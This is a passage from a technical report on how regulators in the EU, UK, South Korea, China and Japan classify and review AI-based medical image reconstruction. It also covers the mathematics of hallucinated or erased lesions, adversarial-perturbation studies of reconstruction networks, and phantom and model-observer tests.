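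Learned image-reconstruction software is unlikely to be placed in class III, although a radiologist could miss a fatal brain haemorrhage on a badly denoised scan. The MDCG's guidance classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's information contributes to the decision, from informing care to making the diagnosis. A general-purpose image restorer is not intended for a specific condition and does not make a diagnosis, so its manufacturer can argue for the lowest level. The FDA's proposed risk grid has the same weakness.

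### Clinical evaluation and notified-body review

Every medical device in the EU needs a clinical evaluation, a continuing review of the clinical data on its safety and performance. For software, the MDCG recommends that the manufacturer show that the output has an accepted connection with the patient's condition, that the software produces it accurately and reliably, and that it is useful in the intended patients. Showing that the output is useful could require a test of diagnosis, since an image is clinically useful only if doctors can find disease on it.

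The regulation generally requires a clinical investigation only for class III and implantable devices. Makers of other devices can rely on published studies or on clinical data from an equivalent device. Equivalence is harder to show under the regulation than in a 510(k) application, because the two devices must have similar clinical uses and technical characteristics, including software algorithms. The maker of a new reconstruction network would therefore struggle to use clinical data from a scanner that uses a fixed formula.

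A manufacturer can argue that clinical data are not appropriate for its device and rely on laboratory testing alone. It must justify this from its risk analysis, the device's interaction with the body and the claims it makes for the device. The exception suits products with modest claims, such as "produces images of the body". A developer could therefore present phantom measurements and sample images, much as it would in the United States. A notified body can reject the justification, so the outcome depends partly on whether its assessors think phantom tests can rule out plausible-looking errors.

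The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, which covers how the company designs, tests and corrects its products. It also examines technical files, though not always for every product. For class IIa, it samples at least one device from each broad category the company makes, and for class IIb, at least one from each narrower group of similar devices. Whether a CT artifact remover is in class IIa or IIb therefore affects how likely the notified body is to read its test results.

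### When the AI Act treats the software as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a medical AI system is high-risk if it is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product needs review by an outside body. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III all need such a review. The AI Act does not change a device's class, but the class largely determines whether the high-risk duties apply.

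A stand-alone MRI denoiser in class IIa meets both conditions because the software is itself the device. So does artifact-removal software sold separately. The manufacturer of a CT scanner with a built-in network has to determine whether the network is a safety component.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed that term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience or quality control do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

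A scanner manufacturer could argue that its network only improves image quality. The Commission's draft, published in May 2026 before the Omnibus became law, gives this argument some support. Its examples of dangerous failures are mostly physical, such as a lift door that closes on a passenger or a car that steers into a collision, and it requires the danger to be more than theoretical. The manufacturer could also argue that a radiologist reviews the image before it affects the patient's care.

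The case for treating the network as a safety component is stronger. The Commission counts incorrect outputs, including false negatives, as malfunctions and illness as harm. A network that removes a tumour from a scan can delay treatment. In the liver study that Delfino and colleagues describe, readers missed metastases on low-dose network images, which suggests that the danger is real. The manufacturer's advertising may also strengthen the case, because the Commission takes a product's purpose partly from promotional material. A company that promotes its network as protection from radiation comes close to claiming a safety function.

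If the manufacturer's argument prevailed, a small company's denoiser, sold separately, would be high-risk, while a similar network built into a scanner would not, even though hospitals cannot easily replace that network.

### What high-risk status adds

EU device law already covers risk management, documentation and quality systems, and manufacturers can combine its requirements with those of the AI Act in one quality system and one technical file, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains. The AI Act's new duties concern how the developer trained the model and how people supervise it.

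The developer must train, validate and test the system on relevant data that sufficiently represent the patients hospitals will use it on, and must check the data for biases and gaps. For its PET software, AiCE, Canon would have to document how many heavy patients were in the training set. This duty does not require the developer to publish the data, so a hospital might still have to rely on the instructions for use.

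The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour and disregard its output. This is difficult if the radiologist sees only the restored scan. Easy access to a conventional reconstruction of the same measurements would make oversight meaningful, although at very low doses that image may be too noisy to help.

The system must automatically log events over its lifetime. A useful log would identify the software version and settings used to produce each image. If a network turned out to erase small lesions at one dose level, the hospital could find the affected patients.

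The AI Act also requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. COMPAMED's *AI Medical Devices* notes that the Act does not use the term "clinical evaluation", whereas device law calls for clinical evidence that the outputs are clinically relevant. A network could meet an accuracy target by scoring well against reference images without anyone measuring what radiologists miss. The AI Act therefore strengthens the evidence about data and design more than the evidence about diagnosis.

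### Dates and the revision of the device regulation

The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The Omnibus sets this date for medical devices because the Act covers them through existing product law. Its earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems.

If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Scanners stay in use for many years, so hospitals could be running exempt reconstruction software well into the 2030s. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This deadline could matter a great deal in countries with public hospitals, if those hospitals count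 as public authorities.

The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which duties it will limit on the grounds that device law already gives equal or better protection. The Omnibus forbids any reduction in overall protection. Documentation and risk management look like candidates for limits, since device law already regulates both. Dropping the training-data duty would be harder to justify, because device law has no rule on training data as detailed as the AI Act's.

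Notified bodies also need new skills. Those appointed under device law may assess the AI requirements for now if the authorities have already checked their competence on certain points, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December, would revise the device regulation and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where few of its provisions apply directly. The Commission would instead have had to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed rules under device law, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament backed the move by a large majority, Medical Device Network reported. On 7 May the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to leave medical devices where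 they were, and the final Omnibus moved only machinery.

The rest of the revision is going through the legislative process separately, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed it as a proposal in March 2026. Any change it makes to software classes would also affect how the AI Act applies. If a denoiser dropped to class I, for example, it would no longer need a notified body and would normally cease to be high-risk.

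### Whether a reconstructed scan needs a synthetic-image mark

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate images to put a machine-readable mark in the output, whether or not the system is high-risk. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Systems are exempt if they only assist with standard editing, or if they do not substantially alter the input data or its meaning.

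The exemption fits a denoiser, which turns an image into a cleaner one, more easily than a reconstruction network. An MRI reconstruction network turns k-space readings, which no doctor could interpret, into an image, so it completely changes the form of its input. The better argument for exempting it is that the image should carry the same meaning as the readings. Conventional reconstruction doesn't raise this problem, because computing an image from measurements with a formula is ordinary data processing.

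The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt "medical image technical processing or reconstruction within medical devices". The scope of this exemption is unclear because its examples (annotations, boxes, contours, circles and heatmaps) are all overlays on a scan, not reconstructions. But the word "reconstruction" would have no purpose if the exemption covered only overlays, and the same list exempts noise removal and sharpening. Ordinary reconstruction and enhancement software is therefore probably exempt from the marking requirement, though the guidelines are not binding and a court could disagree.

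The Commission requires noise removal to leave the meaning and substance of the content unchanged. It also requires a mark when a system removes, replaces or inserts objects in a way that changes an image's meaning. A network that invents a loop of bowel or deletes a metastasis does this by accident. Requiring a mark only on the faulty images would make little sense, because a provider able to identify them would not release them. The Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether an alteration is substantial, and a sensible assessment would consider what the system does in general and how often it changes findings.

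Image-synthesis software is the hardest product to exempt. A breast MRI with computed contrast shows tumours brightened as if the patient had received a contrast drug, and that brightness is the information the doctor wants. A computed tissue stain raises the same difficulty. A manufacturer could call both "technical processing" within a medical device, but they add far more to the input than a denoiser does. The guidelines also exempt some internal business uses, but only if the output is strictly technical and stays within the organisation. Hospitals share scans with patients and other hospitals, so that exemption would rarely help.

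A machine-readable mark would do little for patient safety. Article 50 aims to prevent deception of the public, and radiologists would not see the mark unless their viewing software displayed it. They need to know which network processed the scan and where it tends to fail, and the high-risk duties on instructions and oversight address that need more directly.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has its own device law but still admits products approved under the EU's. A manufacturer can obtain a UKCA mark, the British counterpart of the CE mark, through a UK approved body, or it can sell a CE-marked product after registering it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Transitional rules that Parliament adopted in 2023 keep the CE route open until 30 June 2030 for devices that comply with the current EU regulation. A company that already sells a CE-marked denoiser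 in the EU therefore has little reason to seek a separate British certificate.

Great Britain's device classes come from the EU directives that preceded the 2017 regulation. Those directives had no equivalent of Rule 11, so a stand-alone MRI denoiser can be class I in Great Britain, which lets the manufacturer certify its own compliance, while the same program needs assessment by a notified body in the EU. Manufacturers cannot certify a network built into a CT scanner themselves in either market, because the older rules already put the scanner in class IIb.

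The MHRA plans to move much medical software into higher risk classes. In July 2025 it set out plans for new routes that would let it rely on approvals by certain foreign regulators, and said it would consult on accepting CE marks indefinitely. Accepting them indefinitely would make the EU's treatment of reconstruction software the effective standard in Great Britain for years to come. Manufacturers could not rely on these plans until Parliament changed the law. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

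Northern Ireland follows EU device law under its post-Brexit trade arrangements, so changes to that law still concern the UK government. The government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* sets out the proposed EU revision. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to sales in Great Britain, but a manufacturer that designs one version for all of Europe would probably comply with them there too.

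### South Korea

South Korea regulates digital health products under a separate law, the Digital Medical Products Act, which took effect on 24 January 2025. The same day, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS), which authorises devices, issued a non-binding guideline on generative AI medical devices. The guideline gives examples of such devices and explains how to complete an application, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2025).

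The MFDS describes the guideline as covering generative AI-enabled medical devices in general, not only those that work with text. That description would include a diffusion model that reconstructs a scan. The first generative product to enter a Korean clinical trial, however, drafts readings of X-rays. *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the company Soombit.ai received permission in April 2025 to test this software. Because a radiologist can check the draft against the X-ray, a test plan for this software could not simply be reused for a reconstruction network.

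As in the United States, a developer could dispute whether a denoiser trained on matched pairs is generative, but the product would still need authorisation as a digital medical device.

Technology matters more to a product's classification in Korea than in Europe. In slides for an international regulators' forum, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS, 2025) described plans to classify products that use AI partly by their digital technology, and to accept a wider range of evidence, including data from routine care and performance tests of individual components. A company could then test a reconstruction network apart from its scanner, which would help isolate the network's errors but could not show how well radiologists read the final images. In November 2025 the ministry issued further guidelines on labelling and on how to classify and grade digital devices, according to MLex's *South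 Korea issues more guidelines on AI-applied medical products* (2025).

### China and Japan

China distinguishes software that assists medical decisions from software that does not. The national device review centre's 2022 guidelines put improvements to image quality and imaging speed in the second group, along with automatic measurement and outlining of organs. Under classification principles from 2021, software with an unproven algorithm usually falls into class III, the highest Chinese class, if it assists decisions and into class II if it does not. A detection program therefore faces more scrutiny than a stand-alone denoiser. This distinction is sensible if the denoiser preserves what was in the scan, but a denoiser that deletes a nodule affects the decision just as a detection program that misses one does. The 2022 guidelines still call for developers of both kinds of software to document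 their training data, algorithm design and performance tests.

Japan also divides devices into four risk classes, and CT and MRI scanners are in class II. A private certification body can approve a class II device if official standards exist for it and it fits them. Otherwise the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews it and the health ministry decides. The route for a learned reconstruction feature therefore depends on whether its claims stay within those the standards cover. A claim that the scanner produces images fits much more easily than a claim that it finds more liver tumours at half the dose. The ministry's 2019 evaluation points for AI in medical imaging concern software that supports diagnosis, and they apply poorly to software that produces the image itself.

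### The routes compared

| Place | Usual route for image software | AI-specific rules | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notified-body review; class IIa for most stand-alone software, IIb inside a CT scanner | High-risk duties from 2 August 2028; ordinary reconstruction probably exempt from marking | Duties are law; the marking exemption for scans rests on guidance |
| Great Britain | CE mark accepted, or UKCA mark; some stand-alone software in class I | Advisory commission set up in 2025 | Device rules are law; wider reforms announced as plans |
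| South Korea | MFDS authorisation | 2025 guideline on generative devices, not limited to text | The 2025 Act is law; the guideline is guidance |
| China | State registration; usually class II for stand-alone software that does not assist decisions | 2022 review guidelines that include image-quality functions | Registration is law; the guidelines are guidance |
| Japan | Private certification if standards cover the product, otherwise PMDA review | 2019 evaluation points for diagnostic-support software | Certification and approval are law; the evaluation points are guidance |

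## What mathematics says about images rebuilt from incomplete data

No manufacturer can prove to a regulator that its software will rebuild every image correctly from incomplete data, because such data fit many different images. Mathematicians have worked out which errors a check against the measurements cannot detect, and how large those errors can be. Only tests on scans can show how often they happen in patients.

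### Two pixels and one reading

If an image has two pixels and a scanner measures only their sum, a patient's reading of 10 fits every pair of values that adds up to 10. One such pair is (5, 5), which shows uniform tissue. Another is (9, 1), in which the first pixel is a bright lesion.

Suppose the patient has the lesion, but the developer trained the reconstruction network only on uniform images. The network returns (5, 5), and the lesion disappears. An engineer might calculate the reading that this image would have produced and compare it with the real one, but the image would pass because both readings are 10. A network trained only on patients with lesions would make the opposite mistake, returning (9, 1) for a healthy patient, and that image would pass the same check.

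Average accuracy would not expose the problem either. If 99 patients in 100 have uniform tissue, one has the lesion, and all 100 produce a reading of 10, a network that always returns (5, 5) is exactly right for 99% of patients but misses every lesion.

The two images differ by (4, −4), whose entries add up to zero, so the difference lies in the null space, the set of images n for which An = 0. Here, the null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1). Any image is the sum of a part that the measurements determine and a part in the null space. For the patient with the lesion, (9, 1) = (5, 5) + (4, −4). The reconstruction method has to get the null-space part from its prior.

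In a real scan the null space is very large. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 256 × 256-pixel MRI image, which has 65,536 unknowns. If the scanner records a quarter of k-space, the null space has 49,152 dimensions. Reconstruction still works for most of the image because anatomy is regular and neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other, but this regularity does not predict a small, unusual lesion.

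### Processing cannot add information about the patient

Information theory has a general version of this limit, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the truth about a patient, such as whether a lesion is present, Y the measurements and Z the reconstructed image. If the software computes Z from Y alone, with a model that the developer fixed beforehand, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the two-pixel example both sides are zero. The chance of a lesion is 1 in 100 before the scan, and neither the scan nor any later processing changes it. A generative model that returned (9, 1) for a random 1% of patients would show the right number of lesions, but not in the right patients.

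A manufacturer cannot use the appearance of its images to show that a quarter of the data holds as much information as a full scan. An image must agree with the measurements, but that agreement is not enough to validate it. Stronger evidence has to come from outside those measurements, such as from a fuller scan of the same patient, a biopsy or a phantom, which is a test object with known contents. Programs that receive only a finished image are more limited, because they cannot recover information that the first reconstruction discarded.

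The data processing inequality limits an ideal reader, who extracts everything from the data. A radiologist may still see more in a smoother image, so the inequality does not show that learned images are worse for diagnosis. It also does not rank methods, because conventional reconstruction is processing too and may lose more information than a network does. A developer can therefore reasonably claim that a network helps readers, but needs to test the claim with them.

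### Why accurate methods can be unstable

Now suppose the scanner also takes a faint second reading, equal to one hundredth of the difference between the pixels. This reading is 0 for the uniform image and 0.08 for the lesion image. A network trained on both could learn to return each one correctly, but its output would have to change by a distance of about 5.7 (the square root of 4² + 4²) when the second reading changed by 0.08, which magnifies the change about 70 times. Noise of 0.1 in that reading could then create a lesion in a healthy patient's image or erase a real one.

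Gottschling and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose a continuous method recovers two images, x and x′, to within a small error η, and the measurements of the two images also differ by no more than η. Then, close to the measurements of x, changes of up to ε in the readings can alter the output by a factor of at least

(d(x, x′) − 2η) / ε, for any ε ≥ η

where d is the distance between the images. With η and ε both at 0.08, the two-pixel example gives a factor of about 69. Under the same conditions, some small errors in the readings will make the method add the difference between the two images to a patient who lacks it, and others will remove it from a patient who has it.

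The theorem covers every continuous method, not only neural networks. Networks are especially vulnerable to the problem it describes because ordinary training rewards accuracy on every training image, including pairs of images whose measurements are almost identical.

To illustrate the theorem, the team trained a network on an image with a small tumour and the same image without it. The tumour had a size of 0.4 in the image but changed the measurements by only about 0.006, because the simulated MRI scan recorded mostly the centre of k-space. One slight change to the measurements made the network draw a tumour that was not there, and another made it remove the real one. A conventional method with a hand-written prior left the tumour out even when the measurements were undisturbed. A regulator who required only stability would therefore favour a method that can consistently miss a tumour.

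The theorem followed experiments on existing networks. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested four networks for MRI and two for CT in three ways and compared them with conventional methods.

In the first test, a program searched for a tiny change r to the image that would alter the network's output as much as possible. It looked for a large value of

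½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

where f is the network and λ sets the penalty for making r large. For one network, Deep MRI, a change invisible to the eye produced an artifact that would be hard to dismiss as unphysical. The conventional method was unaffected.

In the second test, the team added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images. A CT network trained only on ellipses lost all of these details. Deep MRI, which was very fragile in the first test, kept them, although its training images had contained nothing similar. Passing one kind of stability test is therefore poor evidence that a network will pass another.

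In the third test, the networks received more measurements than they had been trained on. Both CT networks and one MRI network produced worse images, another MRI network did not improve, and only Deep MRI did better. The remaining network could not accept a different amount of data. Hospital staff can change how much data some scanners collect for each examination, so a manufacturer's results at one setting may not hold at another.

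The obvious remedies have limits. Some networks force their output to agree with the measurements, but two images can both agree perfectly and still differ in the null space. Adding noise to the training data makes networks more stable but somewhat less accurate, according to Granstedt and colleagues. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) show in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that it does not prevent hallucinations.

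### Mapping errors in the null space

An ordinary error map subtracts the true image from the reconstruction, so it mixes mistakes caused by the prior with those caused by noise or a poor model of the scanner. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, separate them. They use the pseudoinverse A⁺, which turns measurements into an image without adding anything from the null space. For a reconstruction x̂, the two parts are

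- measured part: A⁺Ax̂
- null-space part: x̂ − A⁺Ax̂

Subtracting A⁺y from the reconstruction's measured part shows where the method has departed from the data, and does not require the true image. Subtracting the true image's null-space part from the reconstruction's null-space part gives the null-space hallucination map. Hospitals do not have the true image, so this map is useful for development and testing but not for routine care.

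The map is blank wherever the reconstruction's own null-space part is zero, because Bhadra and colleagues did not want to attribute errors to a prior where none had acted. In the two-pixel example, the pseudoinverse also turns a reading of 10 into (5, 5), so the map is blank when the lesion is lost but shows (4, −4) when a false lesion appears in a healthy patient. Real images rarely have null-space values of exactly zero, but a blank map does not prove that nothing is missing.

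Bhadra and colleagues tried the method on simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual data. They trained a U-Net, a common type of network, on 2,500 adult brain images from fastMRI, a public collection of scans. They then tested it on 69 images of adults and 69 of children who had undergone epilepsy surgery, scanned on different machines. They compared it with two methods that use no training images: total variation, which penalises speckle, and deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to each scan. The scores below are medians of SSIM, a measure of similarity on which 1 means identical, and cover only the regions that the hallucination maps flagged.

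| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, as in training | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children after surgery | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The network's clear advantage almost vanished on patients unlike those in its training set, and it produced false structures that the other methods did not. A manufacturer that tested only on patients like those in the training set would have seen only the results in the first row.

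The team flagged regions by smoothing each map with a filter, keeping the top 5% of values and dropping patches of fewer than 100 pixels. They chose the filter width by rule of thumb and do not claim that these settings are the best. Because the cut-off is relative to each image, even a nearly perfect reconstruction has a top 5%. The flagged area therefore cannot serve as a hallucination rate or a pass mark, but the unprocessed map is still useful for finding where a prior has gone wrong.

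The calculation can also be difficult because it needs the matrix A and usually a factorisation of A that ranks image patterns by how strongly they affect the readings. Kc and colleagues point out that independent developers may not have the matrix, which depends on details of the scanner, and that the factorisation can exceed a computer's memory. The calculation is easy for simulated MRI with a single receiving coil, as in this study, because the null space is the unmeasured part of k-space.

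### How large the unavoidable errors are

Iagaru and colleagues ask how much two realistic images can differ and still fit the same measurements, a question that does not require the true image. They call the set of all realistic images that fit given measurements the feasible set, and the greatest distance between any two images in it the set's diameter.

Their first result supports the ordinary check against the measurements. If the noise never exceeds ε, the patient's true image predicts readings within ε of the recorded ones. A reconstruction that passes the check does too, so the two sets of predicted readings differ by at most 2ε. The check therefore catches any false detail that changes the predicted readings by more than 2ε, but it can miss fainter ones.

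The second result concerns methods that return a realistic image, agree with the data and give much the same answer each time. For any error smaller than half the diameter, at least one patient who fits the measurements would receive an image wrong by at least that much. A better network cannot remove this limit, because it depends on the scan and the range of possible patients. Reducing it requires more or better measurements.

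In the two-pixel example with a single reading, the diameter is 5.7, half of which is about 2.8. A method could keep its error to 2.8 for both patients by returning (7, 3), but that image is a faint smudge that matches neither patient and is not realistic. It could also return both (5, 5) and (9, 1), which would show the radiologist that the scan cannot determine which image is correct. A manufacturer that sells software returning one sharp image per scan can use neither option.

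The team proposes two practical tests. One searches a collection of images for very different pairs that fit the same measurements. It found none among more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices, but this reflects the limited size of the collection more than the safety of reconstruction, because two patients' measurements rarely match closely enough.

The other test works on a single scan. The tester takes a detail from another patient, removes the portion that would change the measurements and pastes the rest into the image. If the result still looks realistic, the scan cannot show whether the detail is there. Iagaru and colleagues pasted a cyst and some blood vessels into simulated scans that used an eighth of the data, and the image from a U-Net that received the new measurements showed neither. Much of a larger mass affected the measurements, so removing that portion changed its appearance.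 A network whose images matched the measurements could not have added or removed the whole mass.

This is the most useful of these tests for a regulator because it lists the specific findings that a scan setting can and cannot support. But the tester must know the matrix A, the method assumes that the measurements are linear, and someone must judge whether the altered image looks real. The simulation also used a single coil, while clinical scanners combine many coils, each of which adds information.

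### Provoking false structures on purpose

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to make networks add a particular structure to their reconstructions. They drew a short white line in the centre of a network's reconstruction. A program then adjusted the raw data in 150 small steps until the network's new output matched the altered picture inside the target area and the original picture elsewhere. The program could change each data value by at most a tiny fixed amount.

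Researchers attacked a U-Net and a stronger network, VarNet, by altering data from fastMRI knee and brain scans. Images made from the original and altered data without a network were practically identical, with an average SSIM of 1.00. When the networks reconstructed the images, average SSIM between the original and altered versions fell to 0.68 for the U-Net on brain scans, but only to 0.98 for VarNet. The changes often spread beyond the target, altering the shape of a knee joint or adding what looked like extra folds in the brain.

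Those scores compare each altered reconstruction with the original, which a hospital would not have. Buğday and colleagues therefore tested a more realistic check. They reconstructed the same data with the network and with total variation, then scored how well the two images agreed on three standard measures (SSIM, PSNR and normalised error). If the attack had changed only the network's image, agreement should have dropped, but the scores for clean and altered scans overlapped almost completely. The two methods probably differ so much in texture on every scan that a small false structure hardly affects the scores.

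The experiment shows that a department could not rely on these scores to catch such errors. It does not support the paper's further claim that noise alone could easily cause them, because a program with full access to the network designed the disturbances. The researchers also identified the false structures themselves, without a blinded panel of radiologists.

### Do worst-case results matter in ordinary scans?

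Gottschling and colleagues prove that random noise can cause harmful artifacts with a probability above zero, but that probability could be one in ten or one in a billion. A developer could object that no one is attacking hospital scanners and that random noise is very unlikely to match a carefully designed disturbance. Antun and colleagues concede that harmful artifacts may be rare and that only large tests could settle whether they are.

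Conventional methods may be no more stable than learned ones. The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* describes work by Darestani and colleagues, who found that an older method was also sensitive to small disturbances and that the networks were more robust. Buğday and colleagues cite other research that found networks resilient, and say that the field has not reached a consensus. Instability is therefore a weak reason to prefer conventional reconstruction in general.

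The objection is less convincing for two reasons. First, Gottschling and colleagues produced a false dark area in one Deep MRI image with random noise. The area appeared when they used the worst of 100 noise samples, the worst of 20, and a single new sample. This is only one network and one image, but no program designed the noise. Second, patient movement and differences in anatomy are not random noise, so a developer cannot easily calculate how often they will be harmful.

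Third, the null-space limit applies even without any disturbance. If a faint lesion barely affects the readings, an ordinary scan can produce an image that doesn't show it. The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* notes that the risk of hallucination rises as the scanner collects less data.

Some clinical evidence also suggests that the problem is not purely theoretical. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study by Hakim and colleagues of Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost, which found new artifacts in 84.8% of the accelerated image series, although 94.5% had good or fair quality. In two patients, artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesion. Not all the new artifacts were plausible enough to count as hallucinations, and the faster scan may have caused some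 of them.

Testing a few hundred ordinary scans will not establish how often a network erases lesions. If a network erased a lesion in one scan in 1,000, a test on 300 scans would have a 74% chance of finding no such error. Finding none in 300 would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. A more efficient test would concentrate on the findings that are vulnerable according to the mathematics, which are small, faint lesions whose effect on the scanner's readings is close to the noise at the manufacturer's proposed dose or scan time.

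## Laboratory measurements and automated image scores

Manufacturers do much of their testing without doctors. An engineer can scan a phantom or have a computer score each processed image against a reference image. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and devices with general indications reach the US market largely based on their results. However, most of the methods predate reconstruction networks, and an image that has lost a lesion can still score well.

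### Phantom tests of resolution, noise and contrast

In *Regulatory Science for Evaluation of Medical Imaging Devices*, FDA scientist Ghammraoui (2023) lists the usual laboratory tests for CT reconstruction networks. Most measure resolution, noise or contrast, or check that known materials appear with the right brightness.

To test resolution, an engineer scans a thin wire or a sharp edge and calculates the modulation transfer function (MTF), which is the fraction of the true contrast that the image retains in stripe patterns of each fineness. An MTF of 0.5 at five stripe pairs per centimetre means that stripes of that width appear with half their true contrast.

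To test noise, the engineer scans a uniform, water-like block several times and subtracts the average image, which leaves only the noise. The standard deviation of the pixel values gives its amount, and the noise power spectrum (NPS) gives its texture:

NPS(f) = (pixel area ÷ number of pixels) × average of |N(f)|²

Here N(f) is the strength of the stripe pattern with frequency f in the noise. Two images can have the same standard deviation while one has fine grain and the other has coarse blotches that could hide a small lesion or look like one.

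The contrast-to-noise ratio is the difference in brightness between an insert and its background, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If an insert is 10 units brighter than its background and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 units, the ratio is 2.

The FDA's free software toolkit for MRI, *MRI-IQ-ETK*, generates k-space data for digital phantoms, and developers can feed the data directly into a network. It then measures geometric accuracy, uniformity, ghosting, sharpness and signal-to-noise ratio, and counts how many faint objects remain visible. The simulated scanner has a single coil, so the FDA advises developers to confirm the results with several scans of a real phantom.

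### Why these measurements can mislead

These measurements work best for linear methods. A method is linear if doubling the contrast of an object doubles its contrast in the image, and if the image of two objects is the sum of their separate images. Filtered back projection, the conventional method for CT, is linear, so a test with a bright wire also shows how much the scanner will blur a faint lesion.

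Networks are not linear, so they can treat a faint lesion differently from a high-contrast test object. For example, a crude denoiser might flatten any difference from the surrounding tissue of less than 8 Hounsfield units (the CT brightness scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000). In a water phantom where the noise rarely exceeds 8 units, it would remove nearly all the noise. A wire hundreds of units brighter than water would stay sharp, and an insert with a contrast of 20 units would stand out better than before. The denoiser would pass these tests of noise, sharpness and contrast, but it would delete every liver lesion that is only 5 units darker than the tissue around it.

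Iterative reconstruction, a family of nonlinear CT methods that came before learned reconstruction, refines an image step by step. *Protocol Optimization* (2021) reports that the first statistical versions, which went on sale in 2009, reduced noise in water phantoms by about 75%. Hospitals that relied on such methods to make large dose cuts had promising early results in CT of the blood vessels, but lesions became harder to detect in routine abdominal scans. Noise also stopped being a reliable guide to the dose. Cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise with filtered back projection but raises it by a factor of only about 1.4 with some nonlinear methods, even though the scan collects the same small amount of data in both cases.

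A further difficulty is that developers seldom train networks on images of phantoms. Ghammraoui describes preliminary FDA work that placed the same test objects in a uniform background and in an anatomical one. Sharpness was similar in both, but noise was quite different for some denoising networks. A network that produces low noise in a water phantom may therefore not do so in a patient's abdomen.

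Phantoms are more useful for finding the conditions that make a network fail. The FDA team trained a denoiser only on adult scans and tested it on simulated phantoms from 112 mm across (the size of a newborn) to 292 mm (the size of an 18-year-old). The denoiser risked losing its benefit at the sizes of children aged about one and under, because zooming in on a small body changes the texture of the noise. Two hospital studies that Ghammraoui cites found that commercial networks helped in children's CT, so the loss probably depends on the network and the child's size. A manufacturer could run this test in a few days without exposing any child to radiation.

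Technical standards for these measurements include IEC 61223-3-5 for CT scanners, IEC 62464-1 for MRI and NEMA NU 2 for PET. The American College of Radiology publishes phantom tests for the scanners it accredits. For faint objects in nonlinear CT images, the main document is NEMA/MITA WP 1-2017, a white paper from the manufacturers' trade association. All of these documents rely on simple manufactured objects, so passing their tests does not show that a network preserves real anatomy.

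### Model observers

A model observer is an algorithm that tests whether a faint object can still be found in the finished image, as a doctor would need to do. The crude denoiser would fail such a test because it removes the faint disks, so the algorithm would do no better than guessing.

The FDA offers a free tool of this kind for nonlinear CT methods, FDA's *LCD-CT* (the letters stand for low-contrast detectability). The engineer scans a water-like cylinder that contains four faint disks, from one 3 mm wide with a contrast of 14 Hounsfield units to one 10 mm wide with a contrast of only 3. After many scans, the engineer has a few hundred small squares cut from the images, some with a disk and some without. An algorithm called a channelized Hotelling observer then tries to tell them apart:

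1. It passes each square through a few filters, or channels, each of which responds to patterns of a certain fineness, roughly as human vision does. Each square becomes a short list of numbers, v.
2. From a set of training squares, it calculates Δv, the difference between the average lists with and without the disk. It also calculates K, a table of how noise makes the numbers vary together.
3. It gives each new square the score Δvᵀ K⁻¹ v, which puts the most weight on channels where the disk stands out from the noise.
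4. It compares the scores of the squares with a disk and the squares without one.

The result is the detectability index

d′ = √(Δvᵀ K⁻¹ Δv)

which is the gap between the two groups of scores, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d′ of 0 means that the algorithm is guessing. A d′ of 1 means that a square with a disk outscores a square without one 76% of the time, and a d′ of 2 means 92%. That percentage is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With five channels, K has 15 separate values to estimate, so the tool needs at least 15 training images, and the FDA suggests 100 pairs.

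A manufacturer can use the tool to compare a network with filtered back projection at the same dose and see whether the network makes faint disks easier to detect. It can also compare the network at a low dose with filtered back projection at a higher one to estimate how far the dose could fall. If the disks are equally detectable when the network has half the dose, the manufacturer has some support for claiming a 50% reduction.

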